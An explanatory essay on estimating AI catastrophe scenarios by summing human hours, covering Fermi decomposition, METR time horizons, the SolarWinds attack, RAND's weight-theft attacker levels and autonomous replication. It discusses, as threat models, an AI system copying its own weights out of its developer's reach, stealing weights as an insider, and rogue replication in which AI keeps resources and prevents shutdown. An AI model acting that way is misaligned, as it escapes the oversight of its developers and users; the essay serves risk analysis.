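# Estimating AI catastrophe scenarios by adding up the hours of their steps

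## Adding up the hours of a catastrophe scenario

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI often work from scenarios. For example, an AI system might steal the files that hold another model's learned parameters (its weights), copy itself onto rented computers and keep running without human help, or carry out a cyberattack on thousands of organisations. Nobody can stage such an event to find out how capable a system would have to be, so some researchers try to answer a question that looks easier, which is how much skilled human work the scenario contains. They split it into steps, estimate how long a competent person would need for each, and add the hours. They reason that the scenario may be within reach of a system that can handle work of that length, but probably not of one that manages only tasks of a few minutes.

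Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many AI developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their systems need. A developer who overestimates the hours of work in a scenario by a factor of ten may introduce the safeguard too late.

### Fermi estimates

A total of this kind is a Fermi estimate, a rough figure for an unknown quantity built from quantities that are easier to guess. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the yield of the first atomic bomb test at 10 kilotons of TNT from how far the blast carried some scraps of paper. The accepted value today is 21 kilotons. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, reviewed earlier descriptions of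 the method and found that they share three core steps: breaking the quantity into components, guessing a value for each, and recombining the guesses. Their example is the height of the Eiffel Tower. Someone who doesn't know the height may still judge that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building and that a storey measures about 3.5 metres. That gives 350 metres, which is 26 metres off.

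The Eiffel Tower estimate multiplies its components, as most textbook examples do, but an estimate of working time adds them. The list of steps is the decomposition, and the total of their hours is a summed estimate, which software engineers call bottom-up. The alternative is a whole-task estimate, which they call top-down, where somebody judges the total directly, usually by comparing the task with past cases.

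### The procedure

The estimator first chooses a start state and an end state, because the amount of work in a scenario depends on what the worker starts with and what counts as finished. The estimator then lists the steps that lead from one state to the other.

The estimator must then decide whose hours to count. This reference worker might be a specialist who has done the same job before or a capable professional new to the project, and the choice can change the total more than any error in the individual estimates. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed different people on a small set of METR's own coding tasks. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

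With the worker chosen, the estimator puts a figure on each step in human hours, meaning working time added over everyone involved, so that two people busy for three hours make six. The total is

W = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

where t₁ is the time for the first step, tₙ the time for the last, and W the work in the whole scenario.

Take a harmless case, a small website on which the members of a tennis club can book courts. At the start there is a one-page description of what the club wants and an account with a company that rents out servers. At the end, members can log in and book. The reference worker is a professional web developer who has built similar sites but has never dealt with this club. With invented but plausible figures, the decomposition might look like this:

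| Step | Human hours |
|---|---|
| Set up the server and the web address | 2 |
| Design the database of courts, members and bookings | 3 |
| Write the booking pages | 16 |
| Add log-in and e-mail confirmations | 8 |
| Test the site and put it online | 6 |
| **Total** | **35** |

So W is 35 hours, about a working week. W depends on every earlier decision. If the club also wants its old bookings copied over from a spreadsheet, the end state changes and the list needs a sixth step. If a volunteer who works at a fifth of the developer's speed does the job instead, W becomes 175 hours.

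### Why splitting should help

The statistical case for splitting is that mistakes in different directions partly cancel. Suppose all n steps really take the same time t. Suppose also that each estimate misses by a typical relative amount s, that it misses high as often as low (it is unbiased), and that a miss on one step has no bearing on the next (the errors are independent). The typical error on a single step is then s × t hours. Independent errors do not pile up in full, since some of the high ones meet low ones. Their squares add, which makes the typical error on the total √n × s × t hours. The total itself is n × t hours, so

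relative error of W = (√n × s × t) / (n × t) = s / √n

If a scenario has 25 steps and the estimated hours for each are uncertain by 50%, the total is uncertain by only 10%.

Errors offset each other less when the steps differ in length. Five equal steps with 50% errors would give a total with an error of about 22%. In the tennis club example the error is 27%, because the booking pages make up almost half of the work and errors in the small steps cannot offset a large error there.

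Independence matters much more. If every step carries a common error of size c on top of its own, the formula becomes

relative error of W = √(c² + s²/n)

and the first term does not contain n at all. Give the 25 steps a shared error of 30% and the total is uncertain by 32% instead of 10%. Cutting each step into a hundred smaller ones, each with its own independent 50% error, would only bring this down to 30%. A consistent bias is just as stubborn: an estimator who puts every step a third too low will put the total a third too low, however long the list.

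One person who estimates every step can easily make the same error throughout, because they bring the same temperament and the same picture of the reference worker to each step, and can still see their earlier figures. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) tested the effect of seeing earlier figures by having 285 people estimate traits of animals, such as lifespan and brain weight, and later estimate them again. People who could not see their first answer were more likely to land on the other side of the true value the second time, which is necessary for errors to cancel. Estimating animal traits is very different from planning a project, but the result suggests that figures written down side by side are less independent than they look.

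Errors grow less in a sum than in the products of the textbook examples. When two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), but when two steps are each 20% too high, their total is only 20% too high. Random errors also grow less in a sum than in a product, where nine factors that are each typically wrong by a factor of two give a result that is typically wrong by a factor of eight.

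### What experiments found

The best-known test of whether splitting improves people's estimates had mixed results. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that earlier researchers had recommended the technique too freely. They expected it to help only when the quantity was both very large and very uncertain, because people have little feeling for such numbers. They first reexamined two older studies. On six problems of this kind from one of the studies, direct guesses were wrong by a factor of about 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller, more familiar answers, splitting slightly increased the error, from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

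MacGregor and Armstrong then recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them either to guess ten quantities directly or to estimate components that the researchers combined. Six of the answers had seven digits or more, and combining components was more accurate for five of those. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, the typical error was a factor of 93 with direct guesses and 1.9 with combined components. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median improvement on the six as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

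Splitting did worse on three of the four smaller quantities. The worst case was the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, where the error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. The components of that problem were no easier to guess than the answer, so participants had to guess several hard quantities instead of one. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore advise splitting a problem only when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts do not run strongly in the same direction.

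This carries over only partly to hours of work. MacGregor and Armstrong studied multiplication and explicitly left sums aside. Their seven-digit cut-off would also rule out a scenario of, say, 10,000 human hours, although few people have a good sense of a job that size either. The condition that carries over best is that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. A step such as "set up a server" is easy to estimate because thousands of people have done it. But a step that nobody has done may be as hard to estimate as the whole scenario, in which case listing it separately doesn't help.

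Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, tested sums of working time by asking advanced programming students to predict their own hours, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. The students also gave ranges. These were far too narrow, and almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails. Splitting the project into subtasks did not widen the ranges. An estimator can therefore list many steps carefully and still be much too sure of the total.

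Splitting an estimate into steps also lets other people see its assumptions, a benefit that does not depend on errors cancelling by chance. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 30 groups of four to break general-knowledge questions into parts and another 30 to pool their initial guesses. The groups that broke the questions up were more accurate, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval that reaches slightly below zero. In a further experiment, people who used the method alone also improved, but groups improved more. The group discussions contained more remarks such as "too much" or "too little", and more of that language was associated with smaller errors afterwards. For catastrophe scenarios, making assumptions visible may be the strongest argument for publishing a step list. A critic who thinks a step should take 200 hours and not 20 can change that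 figure and recompute the total.

### Hours as the common unit

Hours became the usual unit for these estimates, rather than money or staff, because researchers now measure AI systems in hours too. AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, used to give no lasting scale. Systems soon scored close to full marks on each one, and those scores could not be compared with scores on its harder replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this problem by ranking tasks from very different tests by how long a human expert needs for them.

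The resulting measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, in human expert time, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long the system runs. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and recorded how long they took. This is measured time, in contrast to an estimate, although for 21 tasks the researchers had to fall back on their own judgement. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. On the longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so a good deal of human effort never enters the figures. The researchers then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve:

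probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a task as long as the horizon has a predicted success rate of 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of 35 hours, the length of the tennis club job, would therefore have an 80% horizon of roughly six to nine hours.

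In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the horizons of recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

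At that pace, even rough totals are useful. If a scenario becomes feasible when the horizon reaches W, and the doubling continues, then misestimating W by a factor of two shifts the predicted date by 3.6 months, and misestimating it by a factor of ten shifts the date by a year.

The comparison assumes that the steps of a scenario resemble the tasks used to measure the time horizon, which are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can mark. The same systems do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

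The total may be too low because it covers only the listed steps, and work that belongs to no single step can be large. Jones writes in *Estimating Software Costs* that integration (making separately finished parts function together), quality assurance and technical writing sometimes take more than 25 percent of a software project's effort. The total may also be the wrong number to compare with a time horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of a scenario may be work that could be divided among many people or many copies of one system.

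## A SolarWinds-scale attack: the 10,000-hour estimate

A 2023 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI risk researchers publish, estimated that a large cyberattack on a government department or critical infrastructure takes a total of at least 10,000 hours of skilled human work. The author, who wrote it during a research fellowship, had no such attack by an AI system to examine and so used state-linked hacking groups as a model. Security specialists call these groups advanced persistent threats, and their operations can last for years. The main example was the SolarWinds operation of 2019 and 2020.

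SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. According to SecurityWeek, hackers whom the United States has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into the company in 2019 or possibly earlier. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add their own code to Orion, and between March and June 2020 customers received that code in ordinary software updates. Up to 18,000 organisations may have downloaded it, but the hackers pursued only a small share of them. SolarWinds counted fewer than 100, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. FireEye, a security firm and one of the victims, discovered the operation in late 2020.

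In the study's broad outline of such an attack, the attackers gather information about the target, acquire resources such as servers and accounts, break in, secure their foothold, and then search the network for valuable data. The author expects most of the work to come before the break-in.

### The arithmetic

The author starts from a claim made to the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. Executives of a breached company have a reason to exaggerate, so the author cuts the number to 200. Fourteen months passed between the first test and the discovery, but nobody supposes that all 200 worked throughout, so the author credits each with eight full-time weeks:

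200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

APT1, a Chinese group, ran its operations through about 1,000 servers. The author found no clear indication of how long it takes to build such a network, but his or her intuition is that it takes months to years of work, and so at least 10,000 hours. That is about five people working for a year, or ten hours per server.

The study's summary gives 10,000 hours as the lower bound for a whole attack, while its conclusion gives tens of thousands. The author doesn't add the hours for setting up the servers to those for the 200 SolarWinds hackers, with good reason. The two figures describe different groups, and if the hackers included the people who set up the servers, a sum would count those hours twice. As a result, though, the lower bound for a whole attack is the same as the guess for one part of it.

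The 64,000 hours therefore come from a judgement about the size and length of the entire operation, rather than from adding up hours for each stage. This makes them a whole-task estimate, and the list of stages plays almost no role in the total. Errors in separate stages cannot offset each other, and errors in the headcount and the number of weeks multiply.

Later in the study, the author does suggest ranges for the early stages, but they fit the total badly. The author says that gathering information for the largest attacks can occupy hundreds of analysts for months. Two hundred analysts would work 64,000 hours in eight weeks, before any break-in. The author supports this range with Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges, which by one estimate took ten highly skilled engineers two to three years to write. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 40,000 to 60,000 hours.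 This is close to the SolarWinds figure, but it covers the writing of one program and is little guide to how long anyone spent studying the target.

### Where the thousand engineers came from

The claim comes from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who made it twice in February 2021. In an interview in CBS News' *SolarWinds*, he put the number of engineers at "certainly more than 1,000". At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), he said there were at least 1,000, all very skilled. Kevin Mandia, the head of FireEye, said more generally at the same hearing that a lot of people were involved.

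Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Smith how he knew. He replied that Microsoft had estimated how much work went into each intrusion and how many intrusions there appeared to be. It had also asked its threat hunters, the staff who search networks for intruders, what they thought was on the attackers' side. He said he had asked around whether the number seemed wrong, and nobody had suggested it was.

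So the claim rests on a Fermi estimate with two components, the work per intrusion and the number of intrusions. Smith's answer gave only the headcount, which does not determine the hours. A thousand people who each spend one week on an operation work 40,000 hours, fewer than the study attributes to its 200 people. The study used a guessed duration to convert the headcount back into hours, although Microsoft's engineers had probably started from hours or something like them.

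It is also unclear how much of the hackers' activity Smith's figure of a thousand engineers covers. He was talking about the collective effort, including what the hackers did inside each victim's network. Microsoft had identified 60 victims among its own customers, and the US government knew of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Several senators cited a newspaper report that the hackers had reached about 30 percent of the victims without SolarWinds software. Lawfare describes the exploitation of SolarWinds as a central part of a larger SVR campaign. If the figure covers the whole campaign, it is too high for the Orion break-in alone.

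Microsoft had something to gain from a large number, since a breach looks more excusable if a thousand experts were behind it. Smith assured Congress that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, and ProPublica later published a former employee's account that disputes this. Microsoft's incentive is a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high, but it doesn't show by how much. The study gives no argument for dividing by five in particular, and a note explains that the aim was only to get the order of magnitude right.

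### The objections to the number

John Gruber (2021), who writes about technology, found the number hard to reconcile with Brooks's law, the software maxim that adding people to a late project makes it later. He was more worried about a team of talented hackers small enough to fit in a car, though he admitted that he knew nothing about the details of the case. His objection is strongest for the code hidden in Orion. CBS News reported that the hackers had rewritten 4,032 lines, which would be about four lines per engineer. But Gruber presumed that much of the engineering went into code that ran after the break-in. Brooks's law also applies less to that work, because separate teams can work on separate victims with little need to talk to each other.

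Errata Security (2021), a blog whose writer created the network tool masscan, argued that the attack took fewer than 100 engineers. On this view, Microsoft estimated what it would need to reproduce the attacks, and reproducing something takes about ten times the effort of making it. Masscan, for example, took about six months of work, but programs that estimate cost from the amount of code put the cost of replacing it at several million dollars. Unlike commercial developers, the hackers also had no specification to meet and could follow up whatever happened to work, so repeating their particular chain of lucky results would be nearly impossible. The blogger adds that large companies often pay ten times what the original investors put in when they buy a start-up.

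The masscan case is the best part of this argument because it compares an estimate made from the finished product with the time the work took, though only for one program and from its author's memory. The start-up comparison is weak because a buyer also pays for customers, patents and the removal of a competitor, which makes the price a poor measure of effort. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had estimated the work that went into the attacks, whereas the argument assumes it estimated the work needed to copy them. Still, the threat hunters may well have imagined colleagues working to Microsoft's standards. If so, they assumed people who worked more slowly than the attackers, and the real number was lower, but the argument doesn't show that it was ten times lower.

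Mandia's testimony allows a rougher check that doesn't depend on anyone's view of software engineering. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the intruders had not worked on FireEye full-time. They might be active for three hours one day, leave for a week and come back for a couple of hours, and this went on for several months. Even five hours a week for half a year would be only 130 hours. If 1,000 people had worked full-time for 14 months, the total would be about 2.4 million hours, or 24,000 for each of roughly 100 victims. Nearly all of that would have to be work FireEye could not see, such as preparation, writing tools and reading stolen documents. The study's 64,000 hours come to 640 per victim, which is much easier to believe.

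### People, weeks and the lower bound

The table shows how the total depends on the two guesses. It treats 14 months as about 61 weeks and assumes a 40-hour work week. The five-person row represents Gruber's carload.

| People | Hours if each works 8 weeks | Hours if each works 61 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 320,000 | 2,440,000 |
| 200 | 64,000 | 488,000 |
| 100 | 32,000 | 244,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 12,200 |

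If as many people as the executives claimed had worked for the full 14 months, the total would be nearly 40 times the study's figure. The public argument was about the number of people, which accounts for only a factor of five. The remaining factor of almost eight comes from the number of weeks, which hardly anyone discussed.

Neither eight weeks nor 61 is well supported. The 14 months begin with a test inside SolarWinds, so they leave out the work of getting in, which may have begun before 2019. They end with the discovery, but the hackers may have finished at some other time. The workload must also have varied a lot over that period. By Mandia's account, four to five months passed between the test and the finished malicious code. The programmers were presumably busy then, while the colleagues who would later search the victims' networks had none to search yet.

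The author defends 10,000 hours as a lower bound, correct to an order of magnitude. This is fairly convincing for SolarWinds itself, because the total falls below 10,000 only if about 30 people did everything in eight weeks, or four people did it in 14 months. The testimony makes both hard to imagine. But the total can't be confirmed because, as Smith put it, the attacker is "the only one that knows everything they did".

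The study applies the bound to attacks in general, where it is much less secure. Asked about comparable breaches, Smith could not think of another operation on a similar human scale, and the minimum for the largest known case does not set a minimum for smaller ones. An attacker with one target instead of a hundred would need fewer hours, and one with a cruder aim might too. Mandia told the senators that disrupting the networks would have been easier than the disciplined theft he had seen. An estimate based on SolarWinds may therefore be too high for a catastrophe scenario that ends in damage rather than espionage.

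The hours needed also depend on the quality of the team. One reader of the study pointed out that skilled workers differ enormously and that a badly chosen team can spend 10,000 hours and achieve little. The author agreed, and said that an exceptional team might need only thousands of hours, while a weak team might need hundreds of thousands. An exceptional team could conceivably need only hundreds, though the author thought that implausible. The 10,000 hours are therefore a rough figure for a competent but unexceptional team, not a lower bound for every attacker. The author thought an AI system trained specifically for hacking would need fewer.

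### Dividing by copies and speed

A human team needs months for 10,000 hours of work, but an AI system could run as many copies at once, each faster than a person. The author therefore divides the hours by both. Human oversight aside, the calculation is

T = W / (N × V)

where W is the work in human hours, N the number of copies, V their speed compared with a human, and T the time until the attack is complete. A single system that works 100 times as fast as a person would finish 10,000 hours of work in 100 hours. A hundred copies at five times human speed would take 20 hours. Any error in W passes straight into the result. With 64,000 hours the same hundred copies would need a little over five days, and with 2.4 million hours they would need 200 days.

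The formula assumes that the work can be split perfectly. On that assumption, 10,000 copies working at human speed would complete the attack in one hour, and 35 web developers would finish the tennis club's booking site in one hour, even though pages can't be tested before they are written. Many steps in the SolarWinds operation also had to wait for earlier ones. The hackers had to enter the company before they could run their test, and customers had to install the update before the hackers could look around inside their networks. Working faster would not make customers install the update any sooner.

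Once the updates were in place, the work became easier to divide because each victim had its own network, but the parts were still not fully separate. George Kurtz, the head of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the committee that an intruder may find e-mails at one company that lead to the next. Copies working on different victims would therefore have to tell each other what they had found, and the formula includes no hours for this coordination.

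The estimate changes a lot if part of the job cannot be split among workers who lack each other's context. If L is the length of the longest such part in hours, the attack takes at least L / V, however many copies there are. If L is 1,000 of the 10,000 hours, that part alone takes 200 hours at five times human speed, ten times as long as the formula gives for the whole attack with a hundred copies. The study doesn't estimate L, and L can't be worked out from a whole-task figure based on headcount and weeks. A list of steps with their hours and order would at least have given a starting point.

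Dividing the hours also assumes that the system can do the work at all. The author explicitly assumes AI systems with human-like skills, including long-term planning, because such an open-ended operation seems to require them. The 10,000 hours can therefore indicate how long such a system would need to work, but not how capable it must be, since its capability is assumed from the start. The author accounts for differences in expertise by supposing that some number of ordinary workers can replace one skilled hacker. An AI system with ordinary skills would then need more than 10,000 hours, so ignoring the difference errs on the side of caution. This substitution works for routine tasks, but for the hardest steps a hundred copies amount to a hundred attempts, which help only if each has some chance of success and the system can recognise one that worked.

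## Theft of model weights: attack methods and attacker budgets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers use these models only by sending requests, so the companies can refuse some requests and watch for misuse. People who hold a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and get around its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

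A thief also saves nearly the whole cost of building the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, points out that a stolen weight file is useful immediately, without further research. Theft is therefore often an early step in a catastrophe scenario. A government or a criminal group might use the stolen model for attacks, or an AI system might copy its own weights out of its developer's reach. RAND counts at least one past case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

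For the 2024 report, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They listed methods an attacker might use, which looks like a breakdown of the theft into steps. They also defined five levels of attacker by people, time and money, which look like estimates for the whole task. Neither gives the number of hours a theft would take, but the attacker levels can be converted into hours to set some limits on the total.

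### The 38 methods

RAND lists 38 methods in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, the supply chain, and human intelligence (working through people). The researchers included a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it or if enough experts vouched for it.

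Each method has a score from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker, based on the chance that a single attacker succeeds against a single target. RAND defines a 1 as a chance of up to 20%, a 2 as 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The imagined target is an average technology company with only standard protection. No method scores 4 or 5 for amateurs, while 13 do for criminal syndicates and insiders, and 29 do for the most capable states.

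These scores do not measure how much work a method takes, because a method may score 5 either because it is easy or because the attacker can put a thousand people on it. The 38 scores for criminal syndicates and insiders add up to 101, but this total has no unit and is meaningless.

Hours for each method would not give a usable sum either, because no attacker needs all 38. The list is a menu, and a theft uses a few items from it. The work in the theft would be the hours for the shortest route:

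W = the smallest value of (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ) over all routes to the weights

Here a route is a combination of k methods that together reach the weights, t₁ to tₖ are the hours for each method, and the estimate is the total for the shortest route. Adding a method to the list can lower the estimate by opening a shorter route but can't raise it, whereas every step added to an ordinary summed estimate raises the total. RAND assumes that there are further methods security experts don't know about, particularly among state attackers, so even a perfect search through the 38 listed methods might give too many hours. The formula could also give too few, because it assumes that attackers know the shortest route in advance and never waste time on another.

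RAND's scores also leave out the work of combining separate methods into one operation. RAND counts a method as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if much of the theft remains to be done. The researchers acknowledge that scores for isolated methods do not capture other parts of an operation or the ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe the methods as individual techniques and expect a real campaign to chain several from different categories.

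Multiplying the scores would not reliably give the attacker's overall chance of success, even though they are probabilities, because they do not show whether the attacker needs every method or only one. For example, if three methods each have a 60% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the overall chance is 0.6³, or about 22%, if the attacker needs all three, and 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if any one is enough. The scores also already account for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that a method depends on, so multiplying along a chain would count the same difficulty twice.

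For the scores in the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts for yes-or-no ratings and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A score of 3 may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, rather than that each thought the chances were about even.

### Combining probabilities instead of hours

Some researchers do estimate probabilities that are meant to be combined. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and used RAND's levels to describe the attackers. They split each attack into steps, but they estimated the chance of success at each step rather than the hours. In outline, the expected damage per year is

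attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that the steps succeed × damage per success

The researchers asked for a best guess and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from these ranges many times and calculated the total each time, which gives a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

This method handles failure better than a sum of hours does, since a step that usually fails lowers the result directly. It also doesn't need an estimate of how much work the scenario takes. To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The answers are still judgements, made by nine experts for one of the nine models and by language models simulating experts on a larger scale. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

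The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Hours have no upper limit either, so experts who roughly agree on whether a step would succeed may still disagree widely about how long it would take.

### The attacker levels in hours

The five attacker levels are easier to convert. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 definitions in a report about a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They asked 20 experts to assess the attackers' capacities, among other things, and left the levels unchanged, but the reprint is not a second measurement of the numbers.

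The table assumes a 40-hour week and 2,000 working hours a year. Most of the definitions give only a vague length of time, such as "several months", so converting it to hours requires a guess.

| Attacker level | People | Time in the definition | Time assumed | Budget up to | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1 | several days | 5 days | $1,000 | 40 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | 1 | several weeks | 5 weeks | $10,000 | 200 |
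| 3. Criminal syndicates | 10 | several months | 3 months | $1 million | 5,000 |
| 4. Leading state institutions, standard operation | 100 | a year | 1 year | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 5. Top state institutions, top priority | 1,000 | years | 2 years | $1 billion | 4,000,000 |

The ten people at level 3 would work 10,000 hours in total over six months, and the thousand at level 5 would work 10 million over five years. These guesses matter less than the gaps between the levels, since each level from the third up has at least 20 times the hours of the one below.

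All of these totals are upper limits on effort. RAND defines each level as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team described, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. A leading intelligence agency that steals the weights in 300 hours has still carried out a level 4 operation. The figure of 200,000 hours is roughly the most that a level 4 attacker would put in, and it is not a sum of the hours each step of a theft would take.

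The ceilings are believable as budgets. According to RAND, the top states can carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year. A hundred at full size would take 10,000 people and $1 billion a year. For comparison, RAND's report cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and the FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Large states could therefore afford such operations, but these figures don't show that stealing weights requires one.

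The hours are also not fully comparable between rows, because the reference worker changes. The amateur at level 1 has limited professional expertise, while the people at level 5 are years ahead of what is publicly known and include specialists outside computing. A hundred thousand amateurs working for a week would match the 4 million hours of level 5, but they would lack the skills of the people at that level.

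Level 3 also covers insiders, such as a senior member of the company's research team. An insider may work alone with far fewer resources than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group the two because defending against them takes a comparable investment, so the 5,000 hours do not apply to insiders. This is a serious gap for AI scenarios. A system that already works inside its developer's network may start out more like an insider than like a foreign hacking group, and it could then steal the weights with far less work than the table suggests.

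### From a security rating to a range of hours

The ceilings are more useful when we know which attackers a company can stop. RAND pairs each of the five attacker levels with a security level. A company at security level 3 can probably stop level 3 attackers, but it has not met the standard for stopping most level 4 operations. Outsiders would then probably need more than about 5,000 hours to steal its weights, and 200,000 or fewer might be enough. The figure of 64,000 hours for the SolarWinds operation falls within this range, though that operation had many targets and a different aim.

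OpenAI and Anthropic are currently in roughly this situation. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter place both companies at or just below security level 3. If a company is just below it, a level 3 team might be able to steal its weights, and even the lower end of the range is in doubt.

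A range from 5,000 to 200,000 hours spans a factor of 40. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they take about 19 months to grow by that factor, so the date when the scenario becomes feasible is very uncertain. Separating the two levels by hours alone also leaves out the state resources of Level 4 attackers, including legal cover and access to communication networks. If a syndicate fails for lack of these, another 50,000 hours may not help.

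### Marginal and full cost

Security specialists often judge how feasible an attack is by its cost. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing a way to exploit a particular web browser. It warns that such figures can mislead when the attacker is a state, because states build tools and infrastructure and use them many times. The marginal cost of one more attack is then much lower than the full cost, which includes developing the capability.

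In hours, let K be the work that goes into reusable tools and infrastructure, m the additional work for one operation, and n the number of operations that share K. Then

marginal hours = m

average hours per operation = m + K/n

full hours for the first operation = m + K

Suppose a state has spent 100,000 hours on its tools and each operation takes another 2,000. Counting the tools, the first operation takes 102,000 hours. Over 50 operations, the average is 4,000 hours, while the marginal figure is still 2,000. All three numbers are correct, and the largest is 51 times the smallest. Two estimators could agree on every step and still publish very different totals because only one of them included the tools.

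The hours in the table are marginal, because RAND sets the budgets for "the specific operation" and lists what the attackers already have separately. Level 1 amateurs have no existing infrastructure, so their marginal and full hours are the same. Level 5 attackers can draw on infrastructure and access "developed over decades", which the 4 million hours leave out. The ceilings for the higher levels therefore apply only to attackers who already have such resources. A newcomer could spend 200,000 hours and still be much weaker than a level 4 agency.

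Which figure to use depends on who the AI system works for. If an intelligence agency gives the system its existing tools, the marginal hours are the right measure, and the full hours would make the theft look much harder than it is. A system that acts alone and starts with nothing must also do some of the earlier work, so the marginal hours are too low for it. But m + K is probably too high, because an agency builds its tools for many targets and a single theft needs only some of them.

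Attackers can also buy tools instead of developing them. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $500,000 in RAND's example would pay for 5,000 hours of skilled work, as much as a whole level 3 operation. If human hours include everyone who contributed, the hours spent developing a tool count toward the total even when the attacker bought it. But a buyer needs only the money and enough skill to use the tool, so the total would overstate how capable an AI system with access to funds has to be.

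## Autonomous replication: set-up hours and running hours

Suppose an AI system has copied its weights to a place its developer does not control. It then needs computers to run on and money to pay for them, and it has to keep both. METR calls this scenario rogue replication, meaning that AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people and prevent others from shutting them down. METR sees it as one of two developments that would make an AI takeover much more plausible. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

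### Why there is no single total

An estimate of the hours needs only four parts: obtaining money, obtaining computers, installing the model on them, and upkeep. If the system does not have its weights at the start, the estimate also includes the hours needed to steal them.

The difficulty is the end state. The tennis club's website was finished when members could log in and book, but replication is never finished, because a system that stops paying for its computers stops running. Obtaining the first money and computers and installing the model make up a task, which takes a certain number of hours. Upkeep is a rate, so many hours a week for as long as the system runs. The work is therefore

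W = S + rT

where S is the set-up in human hours, r the upkeep in hours per week, and T the number of weeks. With invented values of 100 hours for S and 20 hours a week for r, the totals are:

| Time running | Set-up | Upkeep | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 26 weeks | 100 | 520 | 620 |
| 52 weeks | 100 | 1,040 | 1,140 |

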